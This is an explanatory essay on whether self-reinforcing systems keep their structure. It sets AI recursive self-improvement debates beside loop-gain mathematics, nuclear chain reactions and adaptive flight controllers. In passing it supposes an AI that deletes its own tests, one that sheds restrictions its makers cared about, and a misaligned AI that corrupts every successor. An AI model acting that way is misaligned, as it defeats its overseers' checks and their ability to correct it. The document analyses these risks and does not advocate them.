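# Recursive self-improvement: do self-reinforcing systems keep or lose their structure?

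## What is being asked, and how feedback loops are analysed

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements raise its ability, or its successor's ability, to make further improvements. The term is mostly used for artificial intelligence, where an AI system helps to design a better AI system, which is then better at designing AI systems. But self-reinforcing loops are much older than computers. In a reactor, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons. In a test tube, RNA molecules give rise to copies, which give rise to more copies. Some aircraft controllers retune themselves using data from flights that their earlier settings shaped. Scientists and engineers have observed such loops for decades, sometimes with fatal results. Their observations provide evidence on the otherwise speculative question of whether a process that feeds on its own output tends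 to build and keep a working structure or to destroy it.

Writers disagree about how much the term "recursive self-improvement" should cover. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with the classic definition, which is self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve rather than just its ability at some task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds the usage inconsistent. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything humans have invented. The strictest, which Favaro and Clark proposed in 2026, requires the technology to have fully automated the process of improving itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, covers everything from humans doing nearly all the work to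 AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. This wide sense is more useful for studying whether systems keep their structure, because a definition limited to loops that took off would exclude the evidence from those that did not.

### Explosion, flatline or collapse

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for runaway growth its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

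The premises are hard to fault, but they don't establish how large each improvement will be. They give a reason to expect a second machine that beats the first, but not to expect the third to beat the second by as much. Suppose the improvements run 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one forever, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

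The worry that growth might undo a growing system is as old as the argument for an intelligence explosion. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a route to the explosion. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a small extra cost, one with that of a baby Newton. They would teach the last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none existed. In a note at the back, he also wondered whether a brain, real or artificial, with too many neurons would have "insuperable problems of organisation", as a business or a country can when it gets too big. This could explain why people aren't cleverer than they are,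 but he preferred other explanations.

Yudkowsky later recast the argument in terms of feedback. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how quickly an AI might improve itself. The key essay, dated 1 December 2008, starts from history. Natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on brains, which improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains, themselves roughly constant, then worked on knowledge, and progress became exponential or a little faster because knowledge helps people find more knowledge. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms adds a deeper feedback loop, because it improves the system that does the improving. Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received $30 after three years,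 whereas the returns compound if the interest is reinvested.

He argued that if a long, uneven chain of such dependencies is folded back on itself, "it should either flatline or blow up." Progress between these extremes, at a pace humans would find familiar, would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He gave examples of flatlining. A compiler (a program that translates code into a faster form) can process its own code once, become perhaps 50% faster, and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could edit its own rules of thumb, made a few useful edits and then stalled.

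Phil Goetz, a commenter under the original post, called this its most important and most controversial claim. He wrote that the intuition is convincing only if the whole process has no negative feedback, in which a change causes an opposing change, and he thought that was unlikely. Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, so evolution doesn't seem to have run into diminishing returns on the way to them. His own candidate was bureaucracy, which slows economies down. But he said bureaucracy comes from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI held back by something like it wouldn't just get rid of it.

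Goetz has the stronger argument. The evidence from brains extends only to the human level, which is where the argument about AI begins. And in the stomping reply, negative feedback is friction that a clever enough system would remove. Some of it is, but some of it regulates or corrects the system, like a thermostat or a set of tests that rejects broken code. A program that deleted its own tests would change faster for a while, but the changes might not be improvements.

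Another commenter on the same post raised a cruder objection. They argued that replacing parts of a running program usually breaks it, so AI self-modification would produce many more broken AIs than working ones. Yudkowsky answered that plenty of software allows modular upgrades, and that an AI too messy for such upgrades would probably just stay inert.

The forum user KaedeHamasaki (2025) turned this sort of worry into a general theory, suggesting in *KaedeHamasaki's Quick takes* that an AI could optimise itself into failure without ever turning hostile. *When Self-Optimizing AI Collapses From Within* describes the mechanism in four steps: the system models itself, its optimisation loops amplify, its structural slack shrinks, and it collapses at a point of "recursive instability". According to *The Structural Singularity of Self-Optimizing AI*, the system breaks when the recursive load exceeds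 its capacity to stabilise itself.

That could be true of some system, but the forum versions contain no worked model. They give no unit for load or capacity, and no reason why load should grow faster than capacity in a system that is assumed to be getting more capable. Without those, nobody can tell whether a self-modifying program that runs for ten years without failing is a counterexample or just hasn't collapsed yet. The idea is presented in the posts as an open hypothesis, with a request for counterexamples. A related preprint, *Failure of Local Closure in Self-Optimizing Systems*, describes its own central theorem as "intentionally tautological".

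Two other versions of the claim are easier to evaluate. Ou (2026), in *The Dynamics of AI Self-Development System Collapse*, describes a software pipeline that Ou built. One AI agent scans the code and proposes bug fixes and features. The system takes up the highest-priority tasks three or four at a time, and it can commit the results automatically if they pass the tests and fit the existing code. Ou expects such a pipeline, left alone, to fill with bugs that the AI can't find, because it would lack the small course corrections that human developers constantly make. This is a guess rather than an observed result, but someone could test it by leaving the pipeline to run. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis of a narrower loop, in which a language model learns repeatedly from its own output. It concludes that a fully closed loop of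 this kind degenerates, while systems anchored to something outside themselves behave differently.

### Growth and survival are separate questions

Explosion and collapse answer different questions. Good and Yudkowsky asked whether growth runs away, while KaedeHamasaki and Ou ask whether the growing system survives. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a blog post, makes a similar distinction for AI development. Most coverage concerns the speed of the loop, but the author worries more that errors compound and carry the system away from its objective, which could happen at any speed.

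A self-reinforcing system can keep growing or level off, and in either case it can keep working or fail. Reinvested bond interest compounds for as long as issuers keep paying it, and the bonds remain sound. A transistor in thermal runaway passes more current as it heats, which heats it further until it burns out. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls, but the howl stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches full power. The equipment is undamaged, but the howl drowns out the speech. Some memory circuits use self-reinforcement to switch quickly into one of two states and stay there, as they are designed to do.

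The howling microphone also shows that "survives" needs a definition. Structure here means the organisation that a system needs to keep working, and there are three tests of whether it survives. Does the system still function, doing what it did before or something better? Does it keep its variety, the range of parts, behaviours or outputs it can draw on when conditions change? And does it keep its goals and constraints, meaning what it was for and what it was not supposed to do?

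A system can pass one test and fail another. A population of identical organisms may function very well until the first disease. An AI might become more capable at everything and keep its full range of abilities, yet lose a restriction that its makers cared about. Forethought's paper raises a severe version of this case, in which a single AI with bad goals deliberately corrupts every AI that comes after it, while growth would still look healthy. The result of a test also depends on what the person judging the system wants. An electric guitarist may want the same howl that a speaker at a lectern considers a failure.

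### Loop gain

Engineers start on a feedback loop by asking how much of a change comes back after one trip round it. That ratio is the loop gain. Put one unit of change into a loop with a gain of 0.5. Half a unit returns, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches 2: the loop has doubled the input. With a gain of 0.9 the returns shrink more slowly and the total approaches 10. For any gain g between 0 and 1,

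total = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

With a gain of 1.1, each return is larger than the last. The fiftieth is about 117 times the original input, and the total grows without limit. The critical threshold, where changes stop dying out, is a gain of exactly one.

All three of these loops have positive feedback, because a change in each causes further change in the same direction, but two of them are stable. So anyone who claims that a self-reinforcing process will run away, in AI development or anywhere else, has to show that its gain exceeds one. Early radio engineers kept the gain just below one. They fed part of a receiver's signal back into its own amplifier and could multiply the amplification a thousandfold or more, but they had to adjust the receiver constantly, because a receiver that close to the threshold easily crosses it and starts to oscillate.

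A small difference in gain can determine whether a loop levels off or grows without end. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example from nuclear fission, comparing gains of 0.9994 and 1.0006. After a hundred trips around the loop, one unit of input has produced running totals of about 97 and 103 units, a difference that is easy to miss. But the first total eventually levels off at about 1,667 units, while in the second loop the return from each trip doubles about every 1,155 trips, without end.

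Negative feedback has a gain below zero. At a gain of −0.5, a disturbance of one unit produces a correction of half a unit, which is then itself corrected by a quarter of a unit, and so on until the total settles at two-thirds of a unit. At −1.1, each correction is larger than the error it corrects, so the system swings back and forth more and more widely. Negative feedback can therefore also destabilise a system if it is too strong.

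### Limits and memory

A constant gain above one means growth forever, and physical systems don't do that. The systems theorist Donella Meadows held that a system with an unchecked positive loop ultimately destroys itself, and that such systems are rare because a negative loop usually kicks in first. The simplest check is saturation: the loop's gain weakens as the growing quantity gets large. A small equation captures it:

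dx/dt = gx/(1 + x) − x.

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The first term is the reinforcement and the second is steady loss. When x is tiny, 1 + x is close to one and the equation reduces to dx/dt ≈ (g − 1)x, so x grows from a small start if g is above one. As x grows, the denominator grows too, so the reinforcement per unit falls.

When g = 3, the same positive loop makes the system unstable at x = 0 and holds it steady at x = 2. At x = 0 nothing happens if the system is undisturbed, but the slightest nudge upward starts to grow. At x = 1 the reinforcement is 1.5 and the loss is 1, so growth continues until x = 2, where both equal 2. At x = 5 the loss is 5 and the reinforcement is only 2.5, so x falls back. A small extra amount added at x = 2 brings back only a third of itself, so the loop gain there is below 1 and the addition dies out.

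This counts against "flatline or blow up". The process starts well above the threshold, grows, and comes to rest at a definite size. It doesn't need a finely tuned law, because any g above one gives a resting point at g − 1. In that respect Goetz was right. However, if g is a million, the resting point is 999,999, which is an explosion from the perspective of anyone at x = 1. Yudkowsky can also call the levelling-off a flatline, since he used the word for EURISKO, which did improve before it stopped. Saturation guarantees a limit but doesn't determine how high it is, and most of the disagreement about AI is about how high the limit is.

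The cause of the slowdown also matters. The Forethought paper distinguishes running out of room for improvement from strain caused by the system's own growing size or complexity, which could halt growth long before the system reached its best possible form. This strain is Good's problem of organisation again. In such a case the two questions are connected, because damage to the structure ends the growth.

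Positive feedback can also create structure that wasn't there before. Consider

dx/dt = x − x³.

The system can rest at x = −1, 0 or 1. Zero is unstable, so x rises to 1 if it starts at 0.01 and falls to −1 if it starts at −0.01. The x term pushes the system away from zero, and the x³ term, negligible near zero, stops it at 1 or −1. It stays there after the initial push ends, so it stores one bit of information, the direction of that push. A steady push the other way has to be stronger than about 0.385 to dislodge it, and a weaker one shifts x slightly only until the push ends. Electronic memory uses the same principle in a circuit called a flip-flop, where two amplifiers reinforce each other and hold a 0 or a 1 after the input has disappeared.

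The same loop also erases differences between starting points. Starts of 0.2, 0.9 and 4 all finish at 1, so the system retains which side it started on but loses every finer distinction. That suits a memory chip, but it might be disastrous for a process that depends on variety, and the equation would be the same in both cases.

### Generation time

Loop gain measures growth per trip around the loop, so the speed of growth also depends on how long each trip takes, which is called the generation time. With a gain of 1.1, the returns double in a little over seven trips. The Forethought paper gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its speaker, where sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap. At that gain, the howl would double in under a second. If each trip were a six-month project, doubling would take more than three and a half years. If trips can't be shorter than some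 minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. The system therefore can't reach infinity by that date if the improvement per trip is finite, however steeply the improvements grow.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes gain from delay and warns that the speed of AI progress doesn't show whether the process sustains itself. More computing power, money or researcher effort can speed up progress without moving the loop across the threshold, and a loop above the threshold can progress slowly for years if its delay is long.

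The delay also matters for survival, because corrections take time too. If a fault in a self-modifying system doubles every day and the check that would catch it takes a week, the fault will be 128 times its original size by the time the check finishes.

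## Nuclear chain reactions: controlled growth and self-destroying growth

Nuclear engineers can measure loop gain directly, and they call it the multiplication factor, k. *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook* (Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan, 2019) defines k as the ratio of the neutron population in one generation to that in the previous generation. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus and splits it, a process called fission, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by atoms that don't split. The reaction is subcritical when k is below one, critical when k is exactly one and supercritical when k is above one.

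### Chicago Pile-1

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. It was a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium embedded in them. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) explains how the team located the threshold before reaching it. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a subcritical pile multiplies them by roughly 1/(1 − k), like any loop with a gain below one. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and every morning they measured its radioactivity. The reading rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading to get a number that would reach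 zero when the multiplication became infinite. The number was 390 at layer 15, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54, and extending the curve through these points gave zero at about layer 56. The team stopped building at layer 57, with strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in place to keep k down.

On 2 December the physicist George Weil pulled the last cadmium rod out in stages. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) recounts that at an early stage Fermi pointed to where on the chart the neutron trace would level off, and it levelled off there a few minutes later. Shortly before lunch a safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low. At 3:25 p.m. Weil pulled his rod out a little further, and this time the trace kept climbing. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

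The CP-1 run lasted 28 minutes and reached about half a watt. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the pile had no cooling system or radiation shielding, and one backup safety measure was a man with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod.

### Why people can steer a reactor by hand

Nobody could have controlled the pile if every neutron came out at the moment of fission. More than 99% do. These prompt neutrons take about 0.0001 seconds to slow down and cause another fission, according to MIT's *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects*, a set of course notes. The other 0.65% arrive late. Certain fragments of a split nucleus first undergo beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron and becomes a different element, and the new nucleus then releases a neutron. The delay averages 12.2 seconds, so the average generation time is

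0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.2 ≈ 0.079 seconds.

That is about 800 times the prompt figure, and nearly all of it comes from fewer than one neutron in a hundred.

Suppose k is 1.001. With prompt neutrons only, the reaction would go through 10,000 generations in a second and grow by a factor of

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000.

With the delayed neutrons included, it goes through fewer than 13 generations and grows by

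1.001^12.6 ≈ 1.013,

or 1.3%. It takes nearly a minute to double. BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, lecture slides from Brigham Young University, puts the growth at 1.2% using slightly different values. For the Chicago pile, the same arithmetic gives a doubling time of about a minute and a half. Fermi reported roughly a minute, while popular accounts tend to say two.

The average hides something important, which is that a reactor contains a fast loop and a slow one. At k = 1.001 the fast loop, made of prompt neutrons, has a gain of 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.9945. It would die out by itself, and the reaction grows only as quickly as the late neutrons turn up. (If an operator raises k from 1 to 1.001 suddenly, the power does jump by about 18% almost at once, but then it settles into the slow climb.)

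This protection ends at prompt criticality, a k of about 1.0065, where prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without delayed ones. The MIT notes illustrate this with a critical reactor containing 10,000 neutrons. If k rises by half the delayed fraction, the next generation has 9,968 prompt neutrons, too few to replace the original 10,000. If k rises by one and a half times the delayed fraction, there are 10,032. Each generation then takes a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too fast for a person to control the reaction by hand.

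Below that point, controlling the reaction can be almost leisurely. Fermi's operators pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the intensity to rise, and then steadied it by pushing the strip back to its critical position. With one of the strips a centimetre off that position, the intensity would take about four hours to grow by a factor of 2.7. To keep the intensity steady, they occasionally moved a rod a centimetre or two, mainly to compensate for the weather, since changes in air pressure slightly altered k.

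But the delay also slows the effect of corrections, so operators have to plan them in advance. In another MIT example, the power keeps rising for ten seconds after an operator starts pushing the rods in, because the supply of late neutrons is still increasing because of earlier growth.

### A bomb ends its own reaction

Bomb designers want k far beyond prompt criticality. They also leave out the graphite, because fast neutrons shorten each generation to roughly ten billionths of a second. If each fission caused two more, about 80 generations would split a kilogram of uranium in under a millionth of a second. Half of the fissions would happen in the last generation and 99.9% in the last ten.

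So almost all the energy appears at the end, and it blows the core apart. As the core expands, its nuclei move further apart and more neutrons escape between them. Soon k falls below one, and the reaction dies out with most of the fuel unused.

The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which a little under one kilogram, or roughly 1.4%, fissioned. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, of which about one kilogram, or roughly a sixth, fissioned. Since the amounts that fissioned were similar, the shares differ mostly because the Hiroshima design needed much more fuel. It fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another, which left the uranium at its normal density. The Nagasaki design used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium to perhaps twice its normal density. Squeezing brings the nuclei closer together, which raises k, shortens each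 generation, and lets the core expand further before k drops below one.

### Chernobyl

In a bomb, heat lowers k only by destroying the core, whereas in a power reactor it can raise or lower k, depending on the design, long before anything breaks.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away heat. No other power reactors combine the two, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. When the water boils, the steam bubbles (voids) absorb fewer neutrons than the water they replace, so k can rise. The reactor's power then increases and boils more water, which can raise the power further. Such a reactor has a positive void coefficient.

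*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by a safety group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, shows how much this effect depended on the state of the core. With fresh fuel, losing all the water would have lowered reactivity (the distance of k from one) by twice the delayed fraction. With the fuel mix of routine operation, it would have raised reactivity by four to five times that fraction, and a rise equal to the fraction is enough for prompt criticality. The design documents gave the coefficient as negative in both conditions. In normal running, other effects of heat outweighed the effect of the steam, so extra power still reduced k overall and the danger was easy to miss.

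On the night of the accident the operators were preparing a test of the turbine. They had planned to run the test with the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power had collapsed to 30 and they could only bring it back to 200. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and by then almost all the control rods were out. The operators didn't know that having so few rods in the core made the void coefficient more strongly positive. They thought the minimum number of inserted rods was a rule about spreading power evenly through the core. The computer that calculated how many were inserted was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes.

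When the test began, four of the eight cooling pumps slowed down. The operators then triggered the emergency shutdown, which was meant to drive all the rods in, a process that took 18 seconds. But each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, with 1.25 metres of water under the graphite. As a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, so the shutdown initially raised k there.

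The IAEA group concluded that this effect was probably decisive. It thought that steam from the slowing pumps had probably contributed, and that nobody may ever know what started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed the pumps' role. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds, that the automatic regulator compensated, and that the power didn't rise. Dyatlov had his own conduct to defend, but if he was right, the shutdown system was even more to blame. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but never made them.

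After the accident, engineers added fixed absorbers to the remaining RBMKs, enriched their fuel further and sped up their shutdown systems.

In most Western power reactors, steam has the opposite effect. The water that carries off the heat also slows the neutrons, so if it boils, fewer neutrons slow down enough to cause fission, and k falls. Bays and colleagues describe how operators of boiling water reactors reduce power by reducing the flow of water, which lets more bubbles form. A slowing pump, the disturbance that began the Chernobyl test, therefore reduces the power of such a reactor.

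Operators of a few research reactors, called TRIGAs, deliberately push them past prompt criticality in short pulses. The IAEA says specially designed fuel makes this possible. As the fuel heats up, k drops almost immediately, and the pulse ends with the core intact.

Negative feedback of this kind stops the chain reaction, but the core can still be destroyed. Fission products keep releasing heat after the reaction stops, and without cooling that heat can melt the fuel, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

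### The pile as a picture of AI

Yudkowsky wrote *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* a week before he argued that self-improvement should flatline or blow up. In it, he used the Chicago pile to show that a regular cycle can produce a sudden change. The pile's 57th layer was much like the 56th, but adding it let the chain reaction sustain itself. Anyone who predicted its effect from the earlier layers alone would have been badly wrong. By analogy, AI systems might contribute modestly to their own improvement for years and then, after one more ordinary advance, start a process that sustains itself.

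He called the analogy inexact because uranium nuclei all split in much the same way, while nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code over and over, so each improvement has to be new. Still, he suggested that, viewed broadly enough, an AI could be described by an average multiplication factor. Some researchers now try to estimate that factor for AI research as a whole.

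Tyrrell, a commenter on the essay, replied that the story counted against Yudkowsky's argument, because Fermi used a tested model to make an exact prediction, while Yudkowsky was mostly warning Hanson that models can fail. Another commenter pointed out that Hanson's model, a rough line through a few historical events, was nothing like Fermi's either, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not produced the mathematics to quantify his own forecast. That seems right. The pile shows that a process can have a sharp threshold, but gives no evidence about whether AI development has one or how close it is.

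Yudkowsky later drew a different lesson from the same events. He and Nate Soares wrote *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* as an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress that the pile had few visible safety measures and was safe because Fermi understood it, whereas nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They also stress that the margin was narrow, because a reactor does useful work at a k just above one but explodes if k goes 0.65% higher.

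The point about understanding is strong, and Chernobyl supports it, since the operators there had rules whose purpose they didn't know. The point about the margin is overstated. TRIGA reactors cross it on purpose without damage, because the heat they produce quickly lowers k. The outcome depends on both how far k rises and how the reaction's output then changes k.

This is also where the Chicago pile is least like self-improving AI. Fermi's arrangement of graphite, uranium and cadmium set the value of k, and later generations of neutrons were no better at splitting uranium than the first. In recursive self-improvement, the loop's output changes its gain. Chernobyl is a closer comparison because its reaction made steam, which raised k.

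Chernobyl is a poor guide to whether a self-improving system would destroy itself. Every fission heats the core in which it happens, so a large enough surge will ruin any core. An improvement in software need not damage the program that wrote it, because the old version can stay unchanged on a disk while the new one runs. A bad edit can break a program, but the damage comes from a mistake in the edit. More growth doesn't make that damage inevitable, whereas more fission always produces more heat.

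This difference removes one reason to expect a rapidly improving AI to wreck itself, but it also removes the mechanism that stops a bomb. The Hiroshima reaction ended after about 1.4% of the fuel had fissioned, because the explosion blew the core apart. Software that improved itself without damaging itself would stop only if it reached some other limit.

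## Aircraft controllers that retune themselves

Some engineers build feedback loops that change their own gain. Their field, adaptive control, developed in the 1950s through work on aircraft autopilots. An aeroplane's control surfaces turn it much more sharply in dense air than in thin air, so an autopilot tuned for one altitude can respond too slowly or too sharply at another. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

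A self-tuning aircraft controller has two loops. The fast inner loop flies the aircraft. It measures how quickly the nose is turning, compares this with the rate the pilot asked for, multiplies the difference by a number called the gain, and moves the control surfaces by the result. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds weakly, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft swings back and forth. The slower outer loop measures how well the inner loop is working and changes the gain.

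An early design, the MIT rule, moved each parameter in whichever direction reduced the squared error. Engineers soon found that it could become unstable if too much time passed between measuring the error and changing the parameter.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Only one of the three aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

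*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains how the MH-96 set its gains. The aircraft handled best with the gain just below the level at which it would start to oscillate. The MH-96 therefore monitored its own output for oscillations, at around half a cycle per second in the paper's reconstruction. It cut the gain when they passed a threshold and raised it when they didn't. The early radio receivers also worked best just short of howling, but the MH-96 made its own adjustments. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

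On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3. At about 85,000 feet an electrical disturbance degraded the controls, and Adams switched to backups. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the disturbance to an experiment on board. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre then went too far, and the nose began to drift off course. At the flight's peak of 266,000 feet, it pointed 15 degrees to the right. The drift paused there, then resumed until the descending plane was pointing at right angles to its flight path. Ground controllers were still telling Adams that he was in good shape about half a minute before he radioed that he was in a spin.

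Adams came out of the spin after another half a minute, upside down and diving at 4.7 times the speed of sound. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a roughly constant size, which prevented further recovery. The plane was falling into denser air, where each movement of the control surfaces had more effect, so the controller's gain had to fall quickly. At about 65,000 feet the X-15 broke up, and Adams died.

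According to NASA (2015), the X-15 Flight 3-65 accident was caused by a combination of faults, including the limit cycle, that had each seemed harmless within its own subsystem. Edwards Air Force Base's photo caption *X-15 in flight* gives too simple an account, quoting a NASA report as blaming "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". The original accident board blamed distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo, and found that the electrical fault had added to the pilot's workload. NASA reopened the case decades later in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) because no other aerospace accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes electrical, control and instrument failures that affected both the aircraft's motion and Adams's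 decisions, and also criticizes the cockpit design.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller, and 80 seconds into the flight they cut the effectiveness of the control surface on one wing by 80%. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top and went into a spinning dive, and the MH-96 began a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller, the plane completed the flight despite the same fault. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same three researchers, examines how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might together have caused the crash, and again tests a modern replacement.

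The 2008 simulation shows that the MH-96 could have failed in this way, but not that it did. The 80% figure was an assumption, the team had no flight recordings of the crash, and a simple automatic routine replaced the pilot. The simulated plane also never came out of its spin, whereas Adams did. The paper still concludes that modern controllers would have flown all 200 flights safely, but one simulated fault is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

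Judging by all the evidence, the controller probably didn't start the trouble, but it took away Adams's last chance of recovery. Engineers later borrowed concepts from the X-15's adaptive system for NASA's Space Launch System rocket.

### A controller with a proof

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. In the 1960s and 1970s control theorists developed adaptive controllers that did, using a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A small example shows how such a proof works. Let x be the error, such as the number of degrees by which the nose is off course, and suppose that it changes according to

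dx/dt = ax + u,

where u is the controller's correction and a is a constant that nobody knows. If a is positive, an uncorrected error grows by itself. The inner loop applies the correction u = −kx, so the error dies away if the gain k is larger than a. The outer loop adjusts k by the rule

dk/dt = x².

The gain therefore rises for as long as there is any error. To show that this works, choose a gain that would be high enough, k* = a + 1, and define

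V = x² + (k − k*)².

V measures how far the whole system is from having no error and a gain of k*. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2(a − k)x² + 2(k − k*)x² = 2(a − k*)x² = −2x².

This is never positive, so V can't grow, and x and k stay bounded. V falls whenever there is an error, but it can't fall below zero, so the error must approach zero. The engineer doesn't need to know a or k*, as long as a suitable k* exists.

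The proof doesn't show that the gain ends up at k*. With a = 1 and a gain that starts at zero, an initial error of 1 leaves the gain at about 2.4, and an initial error of 3 leaves it at about 4.2. Both gains stabilize the system. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard this as a strength of adaptive control, because the system can behave safely before the controller has learned the correct values.

But the proof assumes that the equation has the right form, that *a* stays constant, and that there are no gusts or sensor errors. It also assumes that the correction acts instantly and in the expected direction. If the controller pushed the wrong way, raising its gain would make things worse. Proofs for more complicated aircraft and machines require similar knowledge, including how many stages of lag separate the control input from the output.

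### How the gain drifts

Real aircraft don't meet these assumptions. Hydraulic actuators, for example, take time to move. Suppose the correction passes through two stages of lag, each lasting a tenth of a second, and a = 1. A standard stability test then shows that k must lie between 1 and 16.2 for stability. Above 16.2, the corrections arrive so late that they make the swings larger. At a gain of 2.4 the lag is harmless, so a test flight might never reveal that the model left it out.

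With a steady push of size 1, such as a crosswind, the error settles near 1/(k − 1) instead of dying away. Because x² never reaches zero, k keeps rising. After about 20 minutes, k passes 16.2 and the aircraft begins to oscillate. The oscillations make x² larger, so the outer loop raises the gain even faster, causing a runaway. A push one-tenth as strong delays the failure to about 32 hours but doesn't prevent it.

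The error shrinks for nearly all of this time, from about 0.7 at a gain of 2.4 to less than 0.07 just before the failure, so anyone judging the controller by its error would think it was improving until it lost control.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, demonstrated this kind of failure in the leading algorithms of the time, which had proofs of stability. They simulated a controller with two adjustable gains, designed for a system with a single slow response. The simulated system also had a fast response that died out about fifteen times as quickly, which the designer's model omitted. They held the command constant and added a small oscillation to the measured output. The output appeared to settle, but one of the gains kept drifting, and control failed within ten minutes of simulated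 time. That gain started at a magnitude of 0.65, and a controller with fixed gains would have stayed stable up to about 17.

The drift occurs because these algorithms multiply the error by another measured signal and add up the products over time. A disturbance in the measurements appears in both signals, and a wave multiplied by itself is never negative, so the sum keeps growing. The team found drift at every disturbance frequency they tried. Filtering the disturbance to make it smaller only slowed the drift.

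They also found that the system could fail faster. When the command oscillated about 2.6 times a second, the lag made corrections push the wrong way, and the system became unstable within 20 seconds, while the gains were still well inside their normal safe range. A slightly larger oscillation at half that frequency did no harm.

An earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that the existing algorithms couldn't be serious practical alternatives to other control methods, but the 1985 version allowed their use where a known stable controller could take over. In a commentary printed with the 1985 version, the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two, so many pairs of gains fitted the data equally well. Disturbances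 could push the controller from one pair to another.

The two explanations are complementary. The lack of information lets the gains drift, and the lag that the model omits makes some of the values they reach fatal.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair, a dead zone, stops the adaptation whenever the error is small. In the crosswind example, if the controller adapts only when the error is above 0.2, the gain stops rising at 6, but an error of 0.2 remains. The engineer also needs to know how large the disturbances will be. If the crosswind were four times as strong, the gain would need to reach 21 to bring the error down to 0.2, but the aircraft would lose control once the gain reached 16.2.

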